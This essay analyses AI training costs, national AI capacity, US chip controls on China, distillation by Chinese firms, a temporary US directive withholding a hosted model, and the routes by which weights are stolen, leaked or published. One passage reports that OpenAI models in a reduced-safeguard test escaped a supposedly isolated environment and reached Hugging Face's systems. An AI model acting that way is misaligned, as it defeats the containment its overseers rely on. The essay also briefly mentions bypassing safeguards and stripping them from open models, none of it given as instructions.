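The rent is the least certain of these inputs, and each extra dollar per GPU-hour would add about $70 million to the bill. The assumed speed is more certain. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a post that disputes some higher estimates of efficiency gains, finds that the fraction of peak speed achieved in large runs varied by less than a factor of two over six years. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so training that way could halve the bill. Many of the Claude models also used considerably less than 10^26 operations.

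One training run for a model near the frontier might cost under $200 million. If costs fell sixfold each year, training an equally capable model would cost $10 million in about a year and a half. If they fell threefold, it would take two and a half to three years to reach that price. An actor that had to buy its chips would need far more money at the start. 29,000 chips would cost around $1 billion at the $30,000 to $50,000 per chip implied by Woodward and Rogoyski's price for a large cluster.

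The disclosure led to a short exchange on the forum LessWrong about what it meant for compute controls. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would have made algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster big enough to use them. If a frontier model takes less compute than the proposal assumed, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another user, 2001zhaozhao, concluded more narrowly that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

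Vladimir Nesov, who writes often on the compute behind frontier models, was less alarmed. Kaplan had said "most" Claude models, so the most capable ones, Fable and Mythos, could have used more. Nesov guessed that the first version of Fable took 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods discovered since would reduce this about threefold. By that estimate, a developer with those methods would still need about 10^26 operations to match it. On this view, the important figure for compute controls is the amount of compute that dangerous capabilities in particular require.

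Nesov is right about that, but a fixed threshold would still fail. If inspectors had watched only training runs above 10^26 operations, they would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. They could lower the threshold each year, but each cut would subject more data centers to inspection, much as Toner's uranium inspectors end up visiting farms. For now this seems manageable, since 29,000 chips are hard to hide. At $10 million, the same calculation gives around 1,700 chips for 100 days, which would be much easier to overlook.

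### What the price of one run leaves out

Defenders of the line between states and terrorists reply first that developing a frontier model takes more than paying for one training run. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. A $200 million run would be 2% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, but even if only a tenth of the total went to research, that would pay for about five such runs. The low training cost that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous likewise covered only the final run, not the research before it.

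This reply is strong when the goal is a new frontier model, but weaker when the goal is to repeat what someone did two years ago, since other people will have published much of the research by then. Even so, debugging and some experiments might bring the total budget for a $10 million run to several times that amount. If the cost of training falls sixfold a year, a project that costs five times as much as its final run becomes affordable about 11 months later than the run alone would.

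Companies also keep their best methods secret. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Pilz and colleagues expected such secrecy to widen the gap between large and small developers.

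Kaplan's figure may depend on Anthropic's secrets. If Anthropic stayed below 10^26 operations by using methods that nobody else has, a newcomer would need more compute to match the model, perhaps much more. The $140 million to $210 million is what the run might cost a company with Anthropic's knowledge.

But secrecy does much less to lower the estimates of *g*. Ho and his co-authors measured the value of compute on LLaMA models, and calculations of the cost of catching up mostly use models whose compute outsiders can estimate with some confidence, which tend to be the more open ones. The measured falls in cost therefore happened despite secrecy, at developers that lacked some of the leading companies' methods. Secret methods add a delay, after which the price still falls.

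The last reply is that skilled people are scarce. Pilz and colleagues assume in their model that an AI system's capabilities depend mainly on compute, but they add that large-scale training is a difficult engineering problem, so having the chips does not guarantee a powerful model. A terrorist group would find it particularly hard to recruit. Few people have managed a large training run, most of them have very well-paid jobs, and a group that advertised for them would attract the police. Recruitment may be a higher barrier than money, but it probably gets lower as runs get smaller, because coordinating 1,700 chips is a more ordinary job than coordinating 29,000, and many more engineers have done it.

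### AI systems as research staff

AI models can increasingly do this work themselves. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study, found that publicly available models usually match or beat skilled humans on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models can complete work that takes a skilled human 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. On METR's largely software-based tasks, the length of task that models can complete at that success rate has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

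Much of the work of training a model is of this kind. Someone has to write the training code, make it run efficiently on many chips and find out why a run has failed. A group with a few competent programmers could give much of this work to AI agents and would not have to recruit from the small number of people who have done it before.

Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that AI makes engineering at a leading company 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the human work, and experiments also need compute. In addition, better algorithms account for only perhaps 60 to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from more compute and data. If a 1.2-fold speed-up did apply to efficiency, a sixfold yearly fall in cost would become about 8.6-fold.

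That estimate concerns companies that already employ the world's best AI researchers. A group without such researchers might gain far more, since AI would supply skills it lacks. Or it might gain less, because its members could not tell when the AI had made a mistake, and a mistake in a training run can waste weeks of expensive computing. AI probably weakens the argument from scarce talent a good deal for routine work, but less for judgement, such as deciding which experiments to run. AI doesn't supply chips, so if skilled labour becomes easier to get, chips will make up more of the remaining barrier and controls on them will matter more.

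The group would also need a model to do the AI research, and it would probably want an open-weight one to avoid being noticed. But an open-weight model able to train other models would already be very capable, and removing its safeguards or retraining it on specialised data would normally be cheaper than training a new model from scratch. Training from scratch would make sense mainly if every available model lacked the one capability the group wanted, perhaps because developers had kept dangerous biology out of the training data. So AI that can do AI research makes training easier mostly for groups that already have a capable model someone else trained.

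### Whether the gap closes

Falling costs let small developers reach older capabilities while the frontier advances. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a small developer ever catches up depends on how one measures capability.

They compare a frontier developer, whose spending grows exponentially, with a "meek" one whose spending stays constant. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The effective compute of the meek developer (its compute adjusted for better algorithms) therefore grows by some factor *a* each year, and that of the frontier developer by a larger factor *b*. Let *P(C)* be the performance that effective compute *C* produces, and *C₀* the compute that both start with. A measure of performance is meek if the gap

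*P*(*b*^*t* *C₀*) − *P*(*a*^*t* *C₀*)

shrinks to zero as the years *t* go by, and "mighty" if it does not.

Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers end up close to that limit. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. The frontier developer therefore stays ahead permanently on most unlimited measures.

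Whether small developers catch up on a skill can depend on how users measure it. A test score cannot go above 100%, so small developers eventually score about as well as large ones. But if a user cares about how many times the error rate has halved, the gap never closes. Under a standard relationship between compute and performance, each halving takes about 90 times as much training compute, and there is always another one to aim for. Fogelson and his co-authors give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, and will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. The other wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible and will always prefer a frontier model.

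An attacker who wants correct instructions for making a known pathogen mostly needs a fixed level of capability. Once a model gives those instructions reliably, a better model adds little, and small developers will eventually be able to train one that is good enough. Hacking is less clear because it depends on the target. Breaking into old, unprotected systems also takes only a fixed level of skill, but a hacker who attacks a well-defended bank has to beat the bank's own models, which keep improving. The cost of training is therefore likely to stop being a barrier to terrorists sooner for biology than for attacks on well-defended computers.

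The theorem gives no dates, so it holds whether small developers reach the ceiling in three years or 30. It also doesn't require the two developers to have equally good methods. For a measure with a ceiling, the gap between them eventually closes as long as *a* is greater than 1. Secrecy and chip controls can delay this by reducing *a*, but they are unlikely to bring *a* down to 1 while published algorithms keep improving.

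In a military rivalry, a government with a constant budget could train more capable models every year and still fall further behind the leaders. To stay close to the frontier, it has to increase its spending about as fast as they do.

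## Which states can rebuild what they are denied

Most states, like terrorists, cannot train a frontier model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that a great power will get advanced AI whatever its rivals do, but they had China in mind, and very few other governments could do the same. A company that guards its weights and chooses its customers can keep a model from Portugal or Peru about as surely as from a terrorist cell, even if it has no reason to.

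Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into "producer states" (the United States and China) and "dependent states" (everyone else, to varying degrees). They say the two producers control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that the fifty top-ranked general-purpose models all come from them. The 90% figure also appears in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The figure comes from a June 2025 Epoch AI study, so the shares may have changed since.

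*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) puts about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States, about 15% in China, and the remaining 10% or so in all other countries combined. China's share is only one and a half times that of those other countries, but theirs is split many ways, while a few Chinese companies can each gather enough chips for a large training run.

### Last year's model

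Woodward and Rogoyski remark that a determined state can always build last year's model, but they also find that no state outside the two producers is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability. These claims can both be true because frontier models keep getting more expensive to build, while any fixed level of capability gets cheaper. They estimate that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions to replicate in 2026.

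A rough formula gives the size of the gap. Let *F* be the cost of a frontier training run today, *B* the most that a state can spend on a run, and *G* the factor by which the cost of a fixed capability falls each year. Frontier costs grow about 3.5-fold a year, so the model that led the field *L* years ago cost *F*/3.5^*L* at the time and would cost *F*/(3.5 × *G*)^*L* now. The state can just afford it when that sum equals *B*, which gives

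*L* = log(*F*/*B*) / log(3.5 × *G*)

Suppose that *F* is $500 million and that costs fall ninefold a year, with a sixfold gain from better methods and the rest from better chips. A state that can spend $50 million on a run is then about eight months behind the frontier, and one that can spend $10 million is about 14 months behind. If the first state's budget stays at $50 million, its lag grows by a little over four months each year, so it will be a year behind after one year and two years behind in less than four. If methods improve only threefold a year, that state's lag starts at ten months and grows by more than five months a year.

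"Last year's model" is therefore about right for a government that spends a tenth of what the leaders do, but it won't stay right for long. The formula also rests on favorable assumptions, namely that the state has people who can manage a large training run, can rent the chips and can learn most of the methods from published work. A state that had to build a large data center first might wait two years before it could start training.

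### Money or talent, but few chips

Many governments are trying to build their own AI capacity. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed "sovereign AI" projects across 67 countries in its latest data, up from one project in January 2023. The money is much more concentrated than the projects. Ten countries account for roughly 90% of the disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. These totals combine announced plans with money already spent, so they probably overstate investment by the countries that have announced the largest plans.

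These projects usually fine-tune an open-weight model on local data rather than train a large model. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of fine-tuning at single-digit millions of dollars per model. But by June 2026 CNAS also knew of 21 projects to train a model from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. It describes all of these as "sub-frontier".

South Korea's A.X K1 is a useful example because its developers published the details of its training. A consortium led by SK Telecom pretrained it in 2025 over about 73 days, using 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips at first and 1,536 later. The model learned from about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 2 × 10^24 operations. That is a fiftieth of 10^26, the level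 that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. Renting the chips at $2 to $3 per chip-hour would have cost about $4 million to $8 million.

That is less than the $10 million that a wealthy cult might be able to raise. A national flagship model can therefore cost about as much to pretrain as a cult's hypothetical one, so the price of pretraining does little to distinguish this state from a non-state actor. The clearer differences are that SK Telecom could buy the chips openly and had Seoul National University, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and several technology companies as partners.

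Britain has the talent but much less hardware than the leaders. Woodward and Rogoyski report that its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Isambard-AI has about 5,400 chips comparable to the H100. A run of 10^26 operations, which would take 29,000 H100s about 100 days, would occupy the whole machine for about a year and a half. The government has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing twentyfold by 2030, but it does not claim in its official documents that this will match the frontier. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.

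France has Mistral, whose open-weight models several other governments have built on. The European Union hopes to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including for gigafactories, but it will still import the chips, and its industrial electricity costs about twice as much as America's. India has put more effort into using AI than into reaching the frontier, and its government supports models for Indian languages, such as Sarvam. India also relies on foreign capital and chips.

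Money constrains the UAE least. It has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, has trained a family of open-weight models called Falcon, and has an agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus. If all the chips for the campus arrive, the UAE may be able to train a model close to the frontier, but to get them it had to accept American export conditions and limits on working with China. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from the UAE and India that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on either the United States or China.

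These states' training capacity depends partly on American companies. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and American companies take part in about half of the national infrastructure and model projects. The United States could prevent most of these governments from building a frontier model by refusing to sell them chips, though it could not take back chips they already have. It has little desire to refuse, because it wants the world to use American technology. But the claim that states can rebuild the AI they are denied assumes that they can still get chips.

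### States under sanctions

Russia, Iran and North Korea matter more to this argument than Britain does, because the United States most wants to keep advanced AI from them. Public evidence about what they can train is poor. Russia is the most capable of the three, and its companies Yandex and Sberbank have trained Russian-language models. Neither Iran nor North Korea has shown a model near the frontier. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) lists both among the more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, so they cannot legally buy advanced American chips.

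States that are denied chips might smuggle them. Gomes describes a network that US prosecutors broke up by December 2025. It smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about eight months, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. At $30,000 to $50,000 each, that would be roughly 3,000 to 5,000 chips. A government with that many chips could train a model like A.X K1 in about a month. A training run of 10^26 operations would take one and a half to two and a half years, and the frontier would have moved a long way by then.

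Smuggling on that scale could therefore let a sanctioned state train a model that matches older ones, but probably not current ones. The state would also need people who could make thousands of smuggled chips work together without the manufacturer's help. Downloading a Chinese open-weight model would be far easier, so a sanctioned state would probably train its own only if it wanted something the public models lacked.

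The table sorts states by what they could probably train. Apart from the first two rows, the last column is a rough judgement.

| States | What they have | What they could train now |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance | Frontier models |
| China | About 15% of it, with many skilled developers | Models a few months behind |
| UAE, Japan, South Korea, France, Britain, India | Money, talent or both, and mostly American chips | Models about one to two years behind, if they keep getting chips |
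| Russia, Iran, North Korea | Some engineers, with little lawful access to advanced chips | Older models at best |
| Most other states | Little or no computing power for AI | Adapted versions of other countries' models |

Among the states that the United States tries to restrict, only China can clearly rebuild what it is denied. The rest of the evidence on whether controls merely delay a state therefore comes from China alone.

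### Chip controls on China

The United States began tightly restricting the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. It later extended the restrictions to other countries that might pass chips on.

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. As Woodward and Rogoyski describe it, the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access to chips, countries under arms embargoes got almost none, and all other countries faced a cap on the computing power they could import. The rule also introduced the first export controls on AI model weights, which applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

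Several allies objected to being in the middle tier. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule but did not formally do so until November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the government had never enforced the rule. Even if enforced, its threshold for weights would have excluded most of the Claude models released in 2026.

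Washington also loosened its controls on China itself. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, but by August it was allowing them again in return for a share of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, the chip SK Telecom used for A.X K1, to approved Chinese customers.

The November 2026 rule tightened the controls again. Until then, Chinese companies could often use data centers abroad to rent the chips they could not buy at home. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data center that rents large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. The rule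 took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so it cannot yet have affected any model on the market.

American policy has been too inconsistent to show clearly how well strict controls would work. For four years, China faced limits that had large gaps and that Washington sometimes relaxed.

### Three months behind

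*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the best recent estimate of China's lag. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a measure built for comparing models over time, to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when it was 93 days behind.

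The lag grows daily until someone publishes a better open model, so the figure at release makes open models look closer than they usually are. But it also makes China look further behind than it is. Moonshot was already selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and counting from that day, the model was only 52 days behind.

Three months may well be too short, since other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compared models on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even without meaning to, so the private tests are probably a better guide to what a model can do.

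The sources also disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. By Raschka's measure, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, so the gap at release has roughly halved. The LessWrong post found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. A safer conclusion is that China has stayed within a year of the frontier, and probably within six months, during four years of chip controls.

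### Why the lag is not a rebuild time

The three-month lag measures how far China's training programmes are behind America's, not how long China would take to replace a denied model. Chinese companies run their own training programmes all the time, and Moonshot must have begun work on Kimi K3.1 Pro well before the American model it matched appeared. A country without such a programme would take years to rebuild a denied model, because it would also have to hire the staff and build the data center.

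The lag also does not measure what China could do alone, because its companies learn from American models by distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, collecting billions of tokens of output from American models since late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say it has greatly shortened development and reduced its cost.

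*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. A US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

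One project that Reuters found shows how the method works. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to Chinese teams because they pay for a difficult answer from an American model once and can then reuse it. The Qwen model was already large and capable before this training.

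The American agencies' case has some weaknesses. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later version, but the mistake makes the details of the agencies' case harder to trust.

The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when Moonshot announced K3, and foreign users had no access to it for nearly three of those weeks. If the agencies are right, Fable 5 can only have influenced the last stages of K3's training. Moonshot may have relied on older American models for longer.

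Kimi K3.1 Pro's performance is also hard to explain by imitation alone. When the model first appeared, Artificial Analysis scored it above Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and below only Claude Opus 5.5, on its Intelligence Index (a different scale from the one Raschka used). A model that learns only by copying others does not normally overtake most of them. So the two people who spoke to Reuters are probably closer to the truth than the US official, although distillation must have saved Chinese companies considerable time and money.

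This dispute affects how well training capacity separates states from terrorists. If distillation were the main reason for China's progress, China would partly resemble a group that depends on someone else's model, and American companies could slow it down by guarding their outputs as well as their weights. If distillation is one factor among several, better guarding would put Chinese companies further behind but would not stop them from training advanced models. Reuters itself notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model does and does not remove the need for advanced chips.

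Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon can buy as many chips as it likes and has more to lose than Moonshot if it breaks its American rivals' terms of use. Ergo may therefore show roughly how far behind a rich company ends up without large-scale distillation, but Amazon may also have put less effort into it.

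Some of China's computing power comes from chips that its companies smuggled or rented abroad, so the lag reflects leaky controls. Johnson mentions reports that Megaspeed, a Chinese company, made $12 billion worth of deals for Nvidia chips, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. A tenth of that sum would buy about enough chips for a training run of 10^26 operations. Tighter enforcement might lengthen the lag considerably, or it might mostly lead Chinese companies to buy more chips from Chinese manufacturers.

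Finally, American companies have unreleased models. Raschka points out that they may have reached a given score in private well before they did in public. Chinese companies may also hold models back, though Moonshot seems to hold back less, since it usually publishes its best weights within weeks. The gap that matters to a government worried about its rival's secret models is probably wider than any of these measures show.

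Distillation, leaky controls and unreleased American models all suggest that China would be more than three months behind if it had to work alone. China can also sell access to models before publishing them, which suggests a shorter lag, but only by a couple of weeks in this case. No published measure can show how much further behind China would be on its own.

### A lead of months as the aim

Supporters of chip controls can accept most of this and reply that the controls were always meant to cause delay. Woodward and Rogoyski, who are mainly worried about the countries subject to restrictions, write that even if a restriction ultimately fails, "it fails slowly", and a state that loses access to the frontier for months or years while AI is improving quickly suffers real harm.

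The faster AI improves, the more a lead of a few months matters. METR found that the length of software tasks AI models can handle was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer with a 93-day lead has models that can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival's models can.

Supporters still have to show that the controls produced the lead. American companies were ahead before October 2022 and would probably be ahead now without controls, since they have more money and a longer history of frontier research. The controls' contribution is the difference between China's actual lag and the lag it would have had with free access to chips, which nobody can observe. China has about a fifth of America's computing power, so more chips would plausibly help it a great deal. But the shortage may also have pushed Chinese developers towards distillation and more efficient methods, which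 won back part of the lost time.

Either way, the supporters' argument differs from the argument about terrorists. A lead is useful only while the United States keeps renewing it with each new model. It doesn't stop China from reaching any given capability, which China will do a few months later. If Chinese companies then publish the weights, the lead also does little for other countries' safety.

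### Switching off a hosted model

The United States has also tried to deny states a model directly, with the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and the more specialised Mythos 5. The Commerce Department's letter arrived on 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company's other models stayed available.

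The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out, and the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software vulnerabilities. The company replied that the technique was narrow, that it had found only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. If that is right, the order denied foreigners very little that they could not get elsewhere. But this account comes from a company with a product to defend, and the government has not given its own in public.

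A second letter on 26 June let Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. International access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, with stricter safeguards. The episode lasted less than three weeks.

Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, says the directive is the first known time the US has used export control powers this way. Earlier controls covered chips or, nominally, model weights. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, American law had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of US software as an export.

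The directive showed that a government can deny other states hosted access within hours. It required no inspectors or agreement with another country, and it worked on every dependent state at once because none of them had the weights. Chip controls on China have not achieved such complete denial in four years. Denial is therefore quite feasible against states that cannot train their own frontier model, as long as the model stays on its developer's servers.

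It was also indiscriminate. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning, and so did Americans. A company could prepare for such an order by checking its customers' nationality, but the distillation campaigns suggest that this would work poorly against a determined state. The security agencies say that Chinese companies used intermediaries to get around American AI companies' regional restrictions. A rule based on nationality would probably block ordinary users in allied countries, such as a hospital in Lyon, more reliably than a well-funded Chinese laboratory.

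President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and to keep the weights of a capable open model on their own machines. They estimate that the computers needed to run such a model for government and essential services would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than competing at the frontier.

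Many of the best open models are Chinese, so an American order withholding a model from foreigners gives them a reason to rely on China instead. China could withhold its future models too, but it couldn't take back the copies that other countries have already stored. A state that stores these models still won't be able to train a frontier model, but it won't need to for any purpose that a model a few months old can serve.

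## How groups that cannot train get models

No terrorist or criminal group is publicly known to have trained a frontier model. Those that use AI use models that somebody else trained, so the premise that they depend on other people's work is well supported. But guarding weights keeps a model from such a group only if everyone who has a comparable model guards it too, because the group needs just one supplier that doesn't.

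A group that cannot train a model could steal the weights, get them from an insider, download a published model, rent access or accept a model as a gift from a government. These routes mostly don't get harder as training gets more expensive, which makes training capacity a weaker dividing line between states and terrorists.

### Stealing the weights

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights. In the best-known break-in at a leading company, in early 2023, a hacker entered an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology, but apparently did not reach any algorithms or training data, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to have no ties to a government.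 The press reported the break-in the following year.

That delay is one reason the lack of confirmed thefts is only limited evidence that none have happened. A company may not know that its weights were stolen, or may prefer not to announce it, and an intelligence agency that had them would keep quiet. Hackers who thought everyone should have the model would probably publish it. The lack of confirmed thefts is therefore stronger evidence that ideological hackers have failed to steal weights than that governments have failed.

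Some events could be mistaken for thefts of weights. IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude* (2026) covers American accusations of distillation, which concern models' answers, not their weights. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, in a test with reduced safeguards, had got out of an environment it believed was isolated and reached the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute this to human failures, including poor isolation of the test. No outsider took any weights, but a leading company had misjudged how well it had isolated a system, and protecting weights takes the same skill.

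A company that met SL3 on RAND's scale should be able to stop a well-funded terrorist group. The group has to overcome the company's security, and a higher training cost strengthens that only indirectly, because companies have more reason to guard expensive models and bigger models take longer to copy. Kimi K3's published weights fill 1.56 terabytes. In *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from the cloud company Hyperstack, four machines each downloaded a full copy in about 32 minutes. SL4 includes a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. At one megabyte a second, the same copy would take 18 days, which gives someone time to notice.

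Good open-weight models also make theft less rewarding, because the thief ends up only some months ahead of what anyone can download. The exception is a model that its developer has not offered to anyone, which outsiders can get only through theft or a leak.

### Leaks by people with access

An insider with access to a model's weights can leak them without breaking in. Companies can limit how many people have access, vet those people and threaten to prosecute leakers, but none of these measures works perfectly against someone who wants the model to be public.

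The best-known leak is of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan, and Meta could not get them back. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral also appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an old version.

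Neither model was among the strongest of its time, and in both cases the developer had given the weights to people outside the company. These cases are therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI or Anthropic could keep a secret among its own staff, but they do suggest that the number of people and organisations holding a copy matters a great deal. The cost of training does not reduce that number, and may increase it if a company has to run a popular model in many data centers.

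### Downloading a published model

Groups that cannot train their own models have so far gained much more from developers who publish their weights than from theft or leaks. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and put the weights online on 27 July. The same day, the team behind vLLM, free software for running language models, published *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), which is mainly a guide for engineers on using the model. A group that downloads such a model therefore also gets a good deal of free engineering.

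Developers cannot recall a model once it is published, and licence terms are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Some licences do little to prohibit misuse. According to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), the licence for Moonshot's earlier K2 model added only one condition to a standard permissive text, requiring very large businesses to display the model's name.

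Users can also remove a model's safeguards, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes, but some models have few to remove. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the model that prompted the Axios article, in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it would help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. It also refused none of the tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military or terrorist uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

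Özcan and her co-authors wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against treating this as proof of safety. The lack of such misuse is some evidence about the safety of the models of that time, but much weaker evidence about Kimi K3, which is far more capable and has been public for only four months.

The only real barrier on this route is the developer's decision to publish. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model because of the risk to cybersecurity. By October, however, Epoch AI was ranking it among open-weight models. Rising training costs could make developers less willing to publish, since a company that spends more on a model has more reason to charge for it. The pricing of Moonshot's Kimi K3 may be an early sign of this. DeepSeek's R1 was much cheaper to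 rent than its American rivals, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute. Moonshot still gave the weights away. If it and a few other companies stopped publishing, groups that cannot train would be left with the models already in circulation.

### What testers found in Kimi K3

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking ability before the weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two experiments.

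The first used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. But Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws. The best closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) reached it for about 20 flaws on average.

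That is a large gap, though zero out of 41 does not prove that Kimi K3 can never fully exploit such a flaw. A model that could fully exploit 7% of them would still fail on all 41 about one time in 20.

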